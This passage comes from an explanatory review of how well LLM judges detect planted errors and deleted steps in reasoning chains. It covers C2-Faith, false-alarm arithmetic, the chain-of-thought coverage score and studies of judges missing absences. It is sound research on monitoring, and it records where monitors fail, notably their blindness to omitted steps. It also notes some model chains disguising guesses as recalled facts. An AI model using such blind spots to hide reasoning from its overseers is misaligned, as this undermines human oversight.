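Planting an error avoids the disagreements among experts over where a natural one begins. Mittal and Arike took this approach in C2-Faith, published in March 2026. They tested three judges: GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The two experiments described here replace a step with one that doesn't follow, while another part of the benchmark deletes steps.

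### One rewritten step per chain

Mittal and Arike kept only the PRM800K solutions in which human labellers had marked every step as correct and useful. That left 450 chains of 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13. In each chain they picked one step at random from between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that a judge could not succeed by inspecting only the first or last step. They then prompted a language model to rewrite that step in the original style but with a subtle break from the preceding steps, such as a reversed inequality, swapped quantities, an unwarranted assumption or a misapplied rule. They left every other step unchanged.

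One edit changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Another changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is correct arithmetic and wrong only because the solution needed 5!. A similar edit to the lamp problem would make step 2 read, "20% of 100 is 20, so the discounted price is 100 + 20 = 120 euros", while step 3 would still begin with 80 euros.

The label is the position of the rewritten step. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the unedited version of each chain as a control.

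### A verdict on a single step

In the first experiment, the judge saw the steps up to and including the rewritten one and had to say whether that last step followed. The false alarm rate is how often the judge flagged the original step when it was shown instead. The last column of the table is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. A judge that flags steps at random scores zero on this difference, which ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy.

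| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest catch rate, but it also rejected almost three in ten of the sound steps. If we subtract false alarms, o4-mini ranks first and DeepSeek-V3.1 last. DeepSeek-V3.1's lead over o4-mini in catch rate could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but both models clearly caught more invalid steps than GPT-4.1.

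### Finding the step in a whole chain

In the second experiment, the judge read the entire chain and had to give the number of the first step that didn't follow, or −1 if every step followed. A broken chain counts as flagged if the judge named any step, even the wrong one.

| Judge | Named the exact step | Flagged the broken chain | Flagged the sound chain | Difference between flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
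| GPT-4.1 | 57.6% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.0% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 |

All three judges flagged about nine in ten broken chains, but they named the right step in only 56% to 68%. Mittal and Arike describe this as a gap between detecting an error and locating it, but the false alarms suggest that the judges may be worse at detection than the first figure implies. GPT-4.1 objected to more than half of the sound chains, so many of its objections to the broken ones may have had nothing to do with the planted step. Stray objections are less likely to inflate the exact-location figures, because they would have to land on one particular step out of about 13.

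Some rise in false alarms is expected, because a full chain gives a judge more steps to object to. But the judges wrongly rejected each step less often than when they judged a single step. At its single-step false-alarm rate of 10.4%, o4-mini would have flagged 76% of sound 13-step chains, assuming independent errors. It flagged 40.4%, which corresponds to about 4% per step. DeepSeek-V3.1's per-step rate fell further, from 29.6% to about 5%. Perhaps a step that looks unsupported makes more sense once the judge sees how the solution uses it.

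When the judges missed the exact step, they were often more than two steps away. The flag fell within two steps of the planted one in only 76% to 81% of the flagged chains. The judges also tended to flag too early, on average by 0.82 steps for GPT-4.1, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.20 for o4-mini. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious instead of reading on to the invalid one.

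False alarms alone would produce much of this pattern. The judge has to name the first step that doesn't follow, and about seven sound steps come before the planted one. With a false-alarm rate of about 4% per step, o4-mini would flag one of those seven in 24% of chains. It put 28% of its flags on the wrong step. The same rough calculation gives 35% for GPT-4.1 and 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with actual figures of 36% and 37%.

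The model best at locating errors, o4-mini, also had the strongest bias toward naming a step before the planted error. It missed by 1.51 steps on average, counting exact hits as zero, and about 90% of that distance came from guesses that were too early. Early guesses added just as much to GPT-4.1's average miss, but GPT-4.1 also named later steps fairly often, which partly offset the early guesses in its average bias. o4-mini's bias was larger mostly because it rarely named a step that was too late.

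### When few chains are broken

C2-Faith contains one broken chain for every sound one. In practice a developer may face a very different mixture, and false alarms matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose that o4-mini reads 1,000 chains, of which 100 have a broken step. At the rates in the table:

- It flags 94.2% of the 100 broken chains, or about 94.
- It flags 40.4% of the 900 sound chains, or about 364.
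- Of the 458 flagged chains, 94 are broken, so the alarm is right about 21% of the time.

Only 68 of the 458 flags, or about one in seven, would name the right step. GPT-4.1's flags would be right 15% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1's 17%. If half the chains contained an invalid step, o4-mini's flags would be right 70% of the time.

Checking the steps one at a time would still produce mostly false alarms. In 1,000 chains of 13 steps each, with 100 broken steps in total, o4-mini would catch 92 of the broken steps and wrongly flag about 1,340 valid ones, so only 6% of its flags would be right.

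o4-mini's approvals are much more useful than its alarms. Only about six of the 542 chains it passes are broken, or 1%, compared with 10% of the chains it was given. A developer filtering out doubtful training data might accept losing 40% of the good chains to get this result, but someone who has to investigate every alarm probably wouldn't.

These calculations are correct only if natural errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones and the false alarm rate is the same for other chains.

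### The edits that o4-mini missed

Mittal and Arike examined the 36 rewritten steps that o4-mini missed in the single-step experiment. The clearest difference from the steps it caught was the amount of mathematical notation. On average, symbols made up 23.5% of the steps it caught and 13.9% of those it missed. The judge can recompute an explicit equation, but a sentence about what to do next may only have to sound reasonable.

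They also sorted the edits by how closely the new text resembled the old, using an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| Type of edit | Similarity | Number | Caught by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number changed | above 0.9 | 130 | 93.1% |
| An operator changed | above 0.9 | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 0.8 to 0.9 | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewrite | 0.5 to 0.8 | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | below 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

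Moderate rewrites were the hardest to catch, though this result is based on seven misses out of 37 and is only suggestive. Mittal and Arike think these rewrites change too much for a judge to find a single wrong number or sign, yet still read as plausible mathematics. Nine in ten edits were minor rewrites or smaller, so the overall catch rates mostly measure how well judges detect small local changes and are weaker evidence about steps where the whole idea is wrong.

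GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught edits late in a chain more often than early ones, possibly because later edits had more preceding text to contradict. DeepSeek-V3.1's catch rate hardly varied with position.

When o4-mini caught an edit, its explanation tended to include phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context". When it wrongly accepted one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike read this as a sign that the judge accepted steps that looked plausible without checking them. The wording is weak evidence for that, because any judge that accepts a step will write that it follows. It would be better to compare o4-mini's explanations for wrong acceptances with those for correct ones. If the explanations for correct acceptances contained more checking, a developer could treat an explanation with little checking as a warning.

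The wording of the steps may be more informative. Missed edits more often contained procedural language such as "let", "substitute" or "just need". One reason is that an instruction is hard to make false. To solve 5 − 19x = 43, a solver would naturally add 19x to both sides, but subtracting 19x from both sides is also legal, if pointless. Changing "add" to "subtract" breaks the logic only if the step also states a result that no longer matches. Otherwise, a judge that has seen only the text up to that point would be right to accept the step.

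### How sound the labels are

Nobody reports having checked C2-Faith's edits by hand. Mittal and Arike argue that the edits are real errors because the rewriting prompt asked for specific logical faults and because all three judges caught 79.8% of them. The second reason relies on the same judges that the test is meant to evaluate, and one of them also rejects 30% of sound steps.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark, gives some idea of how many of C2-Faith's edits might not create real errors. GPT-4o planted errors in PRM800K solutions, and volunteers checked a tenth of the results and passed a little over 92% of them. If C2-Faith's edits failed at the same rate of just under 8%, about 35 of the 450 would not be real errors. That is close to the 36 edits that o4-mini missed. The model's true catch rate could be well above 92% if the missed edits were the faulty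 ones, but nothing shows that they were.

Conversely, some of the approved chains may contain real mistakes, in which case some "false alarms" are correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, reports that researchers guarded against this by testing the labellers on solutions whose bad steps the researchers had already identified. Undetected mistakes are also unlikely to account for most of the alarms. o4-mini flagged 182 of the 450 approved chains. For its real false alarm rate to be 10%, about 150 of those 182 would have to contain mistakes that the labellers missed.

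The prompt is a more likely cause. The printed prompts for both experiments have a place for the steps of the solution but none for the problem. The single-step prompt also requires that all the information needed to derive a step be present in the context. Without the problem, a judge that followed this instruction literally would have to reject step 3 of the sound lamp chain, even though the step is valid, because steps 1 and 2 don't mention a 5-euro delivery charge.

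The C2-Faith results can be compared with those from ProcessBench, whose MATH portion draws on the same collection of problems as PRM800K. Under ProcessBench's scoring, o4-mini would get 63.5 on C2-Faith, DeepSeek-V3.1 53.1 and GPT-4.1 50.6. In 2024 o1-mini, an earlier model in the same series as o4-mini, scored 88.9 on the MATH portion, which is possible only if it accepted at least 80% of the sound solutions. ProcessBench discarded the solutions that experts disputed, which must have raised o1-mini's score. Still, it would be surprising if o4-mini were really that much worse than o1-mini at much the same task.

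*VersaPRM* (2025) provides further evidence that missing information can cause false alarms. It used a judge to label training data for a process reward model, and also tested a simpler prompt that left out the definitions of the step types and the reference answer. With the simpler prompt, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on chains the judge had originally labelled correct, but only from 70% to 62% on those labelled incorrect. Mittal and Arike used a single fixed prompt for each task and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about any judge's abilities. The ranking of the three judges is probably more reliable than their absolute false alarm rates, though it could also change if one model interprets instructions more literally than another.

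Leaving the later steps unchanged also makes a planted error differ from a natural one. When a model makes a mistake by itself, its later steps usually build on and agree with the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge reading forwards may then accept the faulty step and object only later, when the consequences become visible. The paper recommends checking both whether each step follows from the earlier text and whether the next step can build on it.

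The second check would be unusually easy in C2-Faith. The line after "the discounted price is 120 euros" starts from 80, so a judge can notice the planted error without checking the discount. The judge sees this mismatch only in the full-chain experiment, where it should make planted errors easier to notice than natural ones. The mismatch could also lead a judge to blame the correct step after the planted one, which may explain some of the guesses by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 that placed the error too late.

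### Combining the judges

Mittal and Arike note that few edits fooled all three judges and suggest that combining them could raise the catch rate above 98%. That would mean rejecting a step whenever any judge flags it, so the combined judge would also inherit every false alarm. Its false alarm rate on single steps could not be lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 29.6%, and would be about 44% if the judges' false alarms were independent. o4-mini alone catches 92% with a false alarm rate of 10.4%.

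C2-Faith also describes the judges' failures as complementary, but its counts support this mainly for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4.1 missed at least 23 of the 36 edits that o4-mini missed, when about six would be expected by chance. The extra catches come largely from DeepSeek-V3.1, which objects more freely than the other two judges. If only a handful of edits fooled all three, the same counts imply that a majority vote would catch at most about 91% of edits, which is no improvement on o4-mini. A vote might still be worthwhile because it would avoid most of DeepSeek-V3.1's false alarms.

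### Other tests with planted errors

PRMBench is larger than C2-Faith and covers more kinds of fault. It has 6,216 test cases, averaging about two faulty steps each. The faults include contradictions, missing conditions, rules taken from the wrong domain, and circular or redundant steps. A redundant step can be valid, so part of the benchmark measures something other than validity.

The judges did much worse on Song and colleagues' test than on C2-Faith's single steps. GPT-4o caught 58.2% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the sound ones, while an experimental Gemini 2.0 model with thinking caught 49.8% and wrongly flagged 11.0%. Song and colleagues average two ordinary F1 scores, one for faulty steps and one for sound steps. The Gemini model and o1-mini had the highest scores among the models, at 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample. Human volunteers scored 83.8.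 GPT-4o scored 72.0 on steps that contradict established facts but 57.0 on redundant ones.

PRMBench also includes 165 solutions with no planted error, in which a different model solved the problem in its own way. GPT-4o, o1-mini and the two Gemini models tested scored between 98.2 and 100 on these, so they rarely marked a sound step as wrong. The contrast with the C2-Faith results is another reason to suspect C2-Faith's prompts.

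Newer judges do better on tests of this design but can still improve. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies PRMBench's scoring to medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 led the prompted judges with 75.4, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7. On PRMBench itself, *GPRM* (2026) reports 72.9 for a process reward model with 4 billion parameters, so specialized training can compensate for a large difference in size.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on hand-checked flaws, such as circular arguments, scrambled steps and missing steps. All the solutions had right answers. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine judges, caught 83.4%. No judge rejected more than 9.5% of the sound solutions. These flaws differ from C2-Faith's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the results show that judges can have low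 false alarm rates when the prompts are careful and the controls are clean.

Whether a judge catches a planted error depends at least as much on the kind of chain as on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number near the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. The edits had no measurable effect on how often any of three judges accepted the solutions. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 93% of both the altered and the original solutions, Qwen3.6 accepted 98% of both, and a smaller judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals.

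The solutions in that experiment were long thinking traces. Their median length was at least 12,000 tokens (word fragments) on the competition problems, whereas a typical C2-Faith chain has fewer than 200 words. A wrong digit is harder to find in so much text, and it may also matter less, because thinking traces often repeat or abandon calculations. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number affected anything later, so some of the acceptances may be reasonable. Even so, a catch rate above 90% on short, tidy chains does not show how a judge will handle the long traces that current models produce.

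Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones on the same task. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's answers to questions about a database. When the experimenters planted an error of a kind that a judge was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it did little better than chance on natural errors.

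## Noticing that steps are missing

The planted errors described so far were statements that a judge could read and check. To notice a missing step, a judge has to work out what the chain should have contained. Experimenters test this by deleting steps from sound chains and asking judges either to rate how complete the result is or to say whether anything is wrong with it.

### A score for completeness

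Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the coverage score in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which Google DeepMind released in October 2025. They wanted an easy way for developers to track whether a model's chains contain enough of its reasoning for a person to follow, because a person can't spot bad reasoning that the chain leaves out. They prompt a judge to give a score from 0 to 4, using a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4 as an example.

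| Score | What the chain contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the needed reasoning | Random letters |
| 1 | A few relevant ideas or steps | (none given) |
| 2 | Some steps, but several important ones are missing | "I must compute √25 = 5" |
| 3 | Most of the steps, but not all | √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 |
| 4 | All of the steps | The same sum, with the Pythagorean theorem named |

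Under the rubric, a chain earns a 4 if the person who set the task could follow it to the answer without adding any non-trivial reasoning, so routine omissions should not lower the score. But the example that scores 3 loses a point only because it doesn't name the Pythagorean theorem, which most people who know the theorem would recognise from the sum. The rubric's definition and its examples are therefore inconsistent about which omissions are routine and which are substantive.

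Coverage also differs from validity. One of the examples gives the correct derivation, then abandons it for a made-up "Newton's law of triangles", but still scores 4 because the needed reasoning appears in the chain. Emmons and colleagues meant the score for chains that reach the right answer to problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning.

They checked the prompt in two ways, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. First, they took one good chain of thought about balancing a chemical reaction and removed more and more of the derivation by hand. The judge's scores matched their expectations, but only after they had revised the prompt in response to earlier results, so this is weak evidence that the prompt works on other problems.

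In a second, larger check, Emmons and colleagues took chains that had reached right answers on difficult tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and removed random paragraphs, a step that a model had picked out as important, or the entire text. The intact chains scored close to the maximum. Average coverage fell significantly when text was missing, while scores for legibility (whether a person can read and follow what is there) often stayed high. They concluded that the judge reliably detects such damage. Their evidence is averages over many chains, so it supports that conclusion for groups of chains but doesn't show how far to trust the score of any one chain.

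They then scored intact chains from five models and found average coverage between 95% and 99% of the maximum. The judge did find some omissions in these chains. In some of Qwen3-235B's chains, a crucial step seemed to be a disguised guess, or an intermediate result was presented as remembered from a textbook. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge gave similar averages. That rules out some quirks of a single judge, but two models from the same family could easily miss the same gaps.

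### Deleting steps from the C2-Faith chains

Mittal and Arike gave the same rubric to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, the three judges from their planted-error tests. They started from the same 450 sound chains but deleted steps at random instead of rewriting one step. They removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps between 30% and 90% of the way through each chain.

These percentages are easy to misread because they apply only to the steps eligible for deletion, not to the whole chain. In a chain of the median length, 13 steps, the eight steps from 4 to 11 are eligible. At the 70% level, the rule rounds 5.6 deletions up to six, so the judge receives seven steps: the first three, two from the middle and the last two. At the 10% level it receives 12 steps, and any chain of up to 17 steps loses only one.

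The table gives the average scores. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, with the deleted steps in view.

| Level | Steps deleted from a 13-step chain | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3 | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 6 | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Mittal and Arike conclude that all three judges give incomplete chains too much credit. The average near 3 at the highest level is less generous than it sounds, because a score of 3 means that most of the reasoning is present, and seven of the 13 steps, a bare majority, remain. However, three-quarters of the middle steps are gone, and human labellers had marked every one of them as useful.

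### Falling averages and unreliable single scores

The averages fall steadily as more is deleted, much as they did for Emmons and colleagues. GPT-4.1's average drops by 0.87 points between the lowest and highest levels. With 450 chains at each level, the standard error of each average is below 0.05, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Single scores are much less informative, because most chains score high at both levels. GPT-4.1 gave a 3 or a 4 to 93% of the chains at the 10% level and to 58% at the 70% level. The average falls because a minority of chains get much lower scores, while the judge still rates most of them as nearly complete.

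Suppose a developer has a single chain that has lost either 10% or 70% of its middle steps, with equal odds, and treats any coverage score below 3 as a sign of the larger loss. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the developer would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A score below 3 would be good evidence of the larger loss, since 86% of the chains with such scores have lost 70%. But 38% of the chains that score 3 or 4 have also lost 70%, so those scores would be poor evidence of completeness. Smaller losses would be even harder to tell apart. The experiment did not include coverage scores for intact chains, so we can't compare these figures with a false alarm rate.

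Some uses of the rubric need only averages. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120B to reason more briefly and wanted to know how much its chains of thought got worse. GPT-5.6-Luna rated the chains for coverage and legibility, and they combined the two scores into one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 halfway through the training and to 3.48 at the end. It also fell at each stage on the other two tests.

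A judge that overlooks many omissions can still show the direction of such a change, although the real loss may be larger than the scores indicate. Anwar and colleagues also report a worst-case average, which uses the lowest score among four chains for each question. This average depends more heavily on single scores, because the lowest of four noisy scores will often be low by chance.

### What the reference scores measure

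The claim that judges are too generous depends on the reference scores. GPT-4.1 assigned each score using the shortened chain, the original chain and a list of the deleted steps, and no human annotator corrected the scores.

The list draws attention to every deletion, whether or not it matters. Suppose the sound lamp chain loses step 2, a routine omission. A judge who sees only the remaining steps can defend a score of 4. A rater who also sees the missing step has an obvious reason to give a 3, because the rubric reserves 4 for chains with all the reasoning present. At the 10% level, the judges' scores averaged between 0.28 and 0.43 points above the reference, and it isn't clear which scores were right. The reference is more believable at the 70% level, where a reader would probably have to work hard to fill the gaps. Confirming that would require asking people to follow the shortened chains.

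Mittal and Arike acknowledge that using GPT-4.1 for the reference might bias the results towards judges that resemble it. They point out that o4-mini's averages were closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own at every level, which is evidence against a strong bias towards GPT-4.1 itself.

GPT-4.1 scored the same chains under the same rubric both with and without the list of missing steps, which makes part of the experiment easier to interpret. Its average score was between 0.35 and 0.95 points lower with the list. The list also changed which chains it rated as more complete. Mittal and Arike measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the chains in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between GPT-4.1's scores with and without the list was only 0.13 at the 10% level and 0.33 at the 70% level. At the same two levels, the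 correlations with the reference were 0.15 and 0.33 for o4-mini, and −0.01 and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These correlations are low, but they probably make the judges look worse than they are, for several reasons:

- Mittal and Arike calculated each one within a single level, where every chain had lost the same share of its middle steps. The correlation shows whether a judge can tell which of two equally shortened chains lost the more important material. Ranking a mixture of nearly complete and badly damaged chains should be easier.
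- The scale is coarse. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95% of the chains at the 10% level the maximum score, which left almost nothing to rank. Mittal and Arike suggest trying a scale of 0 to 9 or 0 to 100.
- A second set of reference scores from GPT-4.1 might not match the first exactly, and any such noise lowers the correlation for every judge.

The choice of problems also matters, because a judge is probably more likely to fill in missing steps itself when it finds the problem easy. Emmons and colleagues warn that a judge's own ability implicitly determines which steps a chain can skip and still get full marks. They recommend the rubric for problems that are hard for current models, whereas the chains in C2-Faith solve problems from an older collection of competition mathematics.

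### People and models looking for omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with people on the same flawed chains, and they have since added newer models. Each chain describes a picture and a short caption, explains what is happening, and ends with a verdict on whether the behaviour is morally acceptable.

GPT-4V wrote the original chains, and GPT-5.2 and human annotators checked them. To create an omission, Park and colleagues had a model identify the sentences that mattered most to the verdict, removed one and smoothed the transition. To other chains, they added a contradiction or a detail that was not in the picture. Annotators who checked 120 of the altered chains found the intended fault in about 96% of them.

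Each of 800 online workers saw one chain and was asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. They said yes for 39.4% of the chains with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invention. They also said yes for 15.5% of intact chains, so they flagged chains with an omission only about 24 percentage points more often than intact ones.

The verdict also swayed people. When a chain ended in the verdict that the data set's annotators had chosen, participants flagged 4% of intact chains and 31% of chains with an omission. When it ended in the opposite verdict, they flagged 27% and 48%. Some participants apparently took a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning.

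On a scale of 1 to 7, participants who noticed a fault rated their trust in the system at 2.0 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.1, almost the same as the 3.2 for intact chains. Park and colleagues don't infer that trust makes people less attentive, since the experiment can't show whether the trust or the missed fault came first.

They also varied the tone of the chains by adding hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. A confident tone had no clear effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The effect on error reports was largest for omissions.

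It is less certain that a confident tone made people worse at finding faults. The paper describes the tone figures as averages over the three kinds of fault, but the catch rates for those faults average 58%, well above all three tone figures. Including the intact chains lowers the average to about 48%, which fits much better. The tone figures therefore probably include false alarms as well as catches, and part of the drop could come from people flagging fewer chains overall, whether faulty or intact.

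#### How the judges compared

Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for the same faults. They caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, 50% to 88% of the inventions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The ordering was similar for the human participants.

Park and colleagues compared three prompts and found that the wording made a large difference. The generic prompt asked the question that the people had answered. The second defined omissions, contradictions and inventions and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing.

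| Chains flagged | Generic question | Definitions of each fault | Directed at omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (false alarms) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| With an omission | 31% | 79% | 90% |
| With a contradiction | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| With an invention | 82% | 99% | 80% |

With the generic question, the judge flagged chains with omissions only 11 percentage points more often than intact ones. With the definitions, the difference rose to 59 points and false alarms did not increase. Perhaps the judge had already detected some of the gaps but did not classify a missing premise as a "factual or logical error". The human participants also answered the generic question, so their 39% may also underestimate what they could have found with a clearer one.

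Telling the judge to look for omissions made it worse at distinguishing incomplete chains from intact ones. It caught 11 percentage points more of the omissions than it did when given the definitions, but it also flagged half of the intact chains, so the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates shrank to 40 points.

The catch rate would probably be lower than 79% on new material. GPT-5.2 had screened the altered chains using the same definitions, and Park and colleagues rewrote any in which it could not find the intended fault. This selection favours a judge that uses those definitions, especially if the judge is also GPT-5.2.

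Another test measured self-consistency by having a judge examine 50 chains of each kind five times. The judge caught the contradictions in every run and the inventions in 95.6% of runs, but the omissions in only 28.4%. It missed 29 of the 50 omissions every time and caught the other 21 in about two-thirds of runs. If each omission had had a 28.4% chance of being caught on every run, the judge would have caught about 81% of them at least once, rather than 42%. Park and colleagues describe the detection of omissions as unstable, but most of the misses were consistent across runs. Running the judge again would therefore help only with the 21 omissions it sometimes caught.

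The 29 might be gaps that the judge can't detect, or gaps that no sensible reader would object to. Park and colleagues raise the second possibility for their human participants. For instance, few readers would call it an error if a chain went from "a man is cutting the lock off a stranger's bicycle" to "he is acting wrongly" without the step "stealing is wrong".

The same ambiguity affects the paper's finding that omissions are the most common fault in chains that models write without experimenters' edits. GPT-5.2 labelled chains from all six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. But when Park and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 scenarios with GPT-5.2 also writing the chains, it found any fault in only 19% to 26% of them, depending on the prompt. The labelling prompt flags 20% of intact chains, so false alarms alone could explain most of those faults. Human reviewers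 of a sample from the main exercise reached 92% agreement, which suggests that the labels aren't arbitrary, but many of the omissions labelled as faults may still be routine.

### Passing solutions with a deleted step

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) reported even lower catch rates. Four small and mid-sized models judged whether the answer followed in 150 worked solutions to grade-school word problems. Each solution appeared in three versions, one intact, one with a required calculation deleted, and one with an invented supporting fact.

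| Judge | Flagged intact solutions | Flagged solutions with a deleted step | Flagged solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. They had good reason to, because the question was whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. A reader could infer many of the deleted calculations from the problem and the remaining lines. If we delete step 2 from the lamp chain, for example, 85 euros is still the right price and still follows from the problem. Madiraju acknowledges this and concludes only that the judges are insensitive to omitted steps.

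If every deleted step were a routine omission, the ideal judge would pass every solution. In the table, Gemma-4-E2B looks like the best judge at noticing missing steps, but it would then be the worst, because all of its objections would be false alarms. We can't say which judge did well without knowing which deletions mattered.

The smaller judges' results are uninformative for another reason. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" for 148 of the 150 solutions in one condition, so it may not have been checking anything. Gemma-4-26B flagged almost 30% of the invented facts, so its 95.3% pass rate for deleted steps doesn't come from approving everything. It may have sensibly tolerated routine omissions, or it may have failed to notice them. All of these judges are far smaller than frontier models, so the results are weak evidence about how frontier models would perform.

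### Signs that judges overlook absences

Some evidence from outside reasoning chains suggests that tolerance isn't the whole explanation. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Listing the omissions was the entire task, so the models had no reason to treat any omission as too obvious to report.

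GPT-4.1 had an average F1 score of 49.3% at finding missing lines, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, scored 71.2%. Three of the models also looked for added lines, and scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When Fu and colleagues marked each place where a line was missing, scores for finding missing lines rose by 35.7% on average.

They suggest the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of the text it has read. Attention works by matching against text that is present, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. The success of the markers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look. The weakness wasn't universal, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4% on number sequences. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

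Fox, Markham and colleagues tested judges on a more realistic task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and checks the clinical note that an AI system drafted from it. The researchers removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw. A judge that guessed would do this 50% of the time.

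Eight simple versions of a judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Even the four that were explicitly asked whether anything important was missing scored only 54% to 63%. The best version scored slightly higher, 68%, on omissions that were critical to the patient's care. If it had only been tolerating unimportant gaps, it should have done much better on the critical ones.

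This is limited evidence about chains of thought, because a fact missing from a clinical note differs from an inference missing from an argument, and these eight judges had to answer without extended reasoning. People also don't always find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught both about equally often, though only a quarter to a third of each.

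Judges were better at finding omissions when they checked for named items one by one instead of searching for whatever was missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, published in 2026, explains why this should help: a reviewer can see an included error on the page, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it. In the clinical experiment, a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note caught 36.9% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The same prompt did little better than guessing when the judge had no room to reason.

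A model judging mathematics can use a similar method if it has a reference solution. *From Proof to Program* (2025) had GPT-5 break the reference into its smallest logical steps and mark whether each appears in the solution under review. The prompt allows an equivalent justification in place of the original step, which is necessary because a sound solution may use different steps. A new problem has no reference, so the judge would have to work out the needed steps itself.

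Even a judge that identifies a gap may not lower its score. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, a judge may correctly point out that a proof lacks a fundamental assumption and still award generous partial credit. A high coverage score therefore doesn't prove that the judge overlooked the omission. The judges in C2-Faith had to write a brief justification for each score, and counting how many justifications for high scores mentioned the gap would show how often judges identified it without lowering the score.

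### Separating tolerance from blindness

To distinguish tolerating routine omissions from missing substantive ones, an experiment could keep the text of the chain the same and change whether a reader can fill the gap. The earlier proof that x² ≥ x, which skips the numbers between 0 and 1, would suit this test. The omission is substantive if the problem is about real numbers. If the problem is about whole numbers, the same two lines prove the claim and omit only the remark that no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, which any competent reader can supply.

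A judge that accepts the proof for whole numbers but rejects it for real numbers can notice the missing step, but tolerates it in the whole-number case. The experiment would also need chains with a plain error, such as a wrong sum, to check that the judge ever rejects a chain, and Madiraju recommends this control. The table shows how four kinds of judge would answer if asked whether the conclusion follows.

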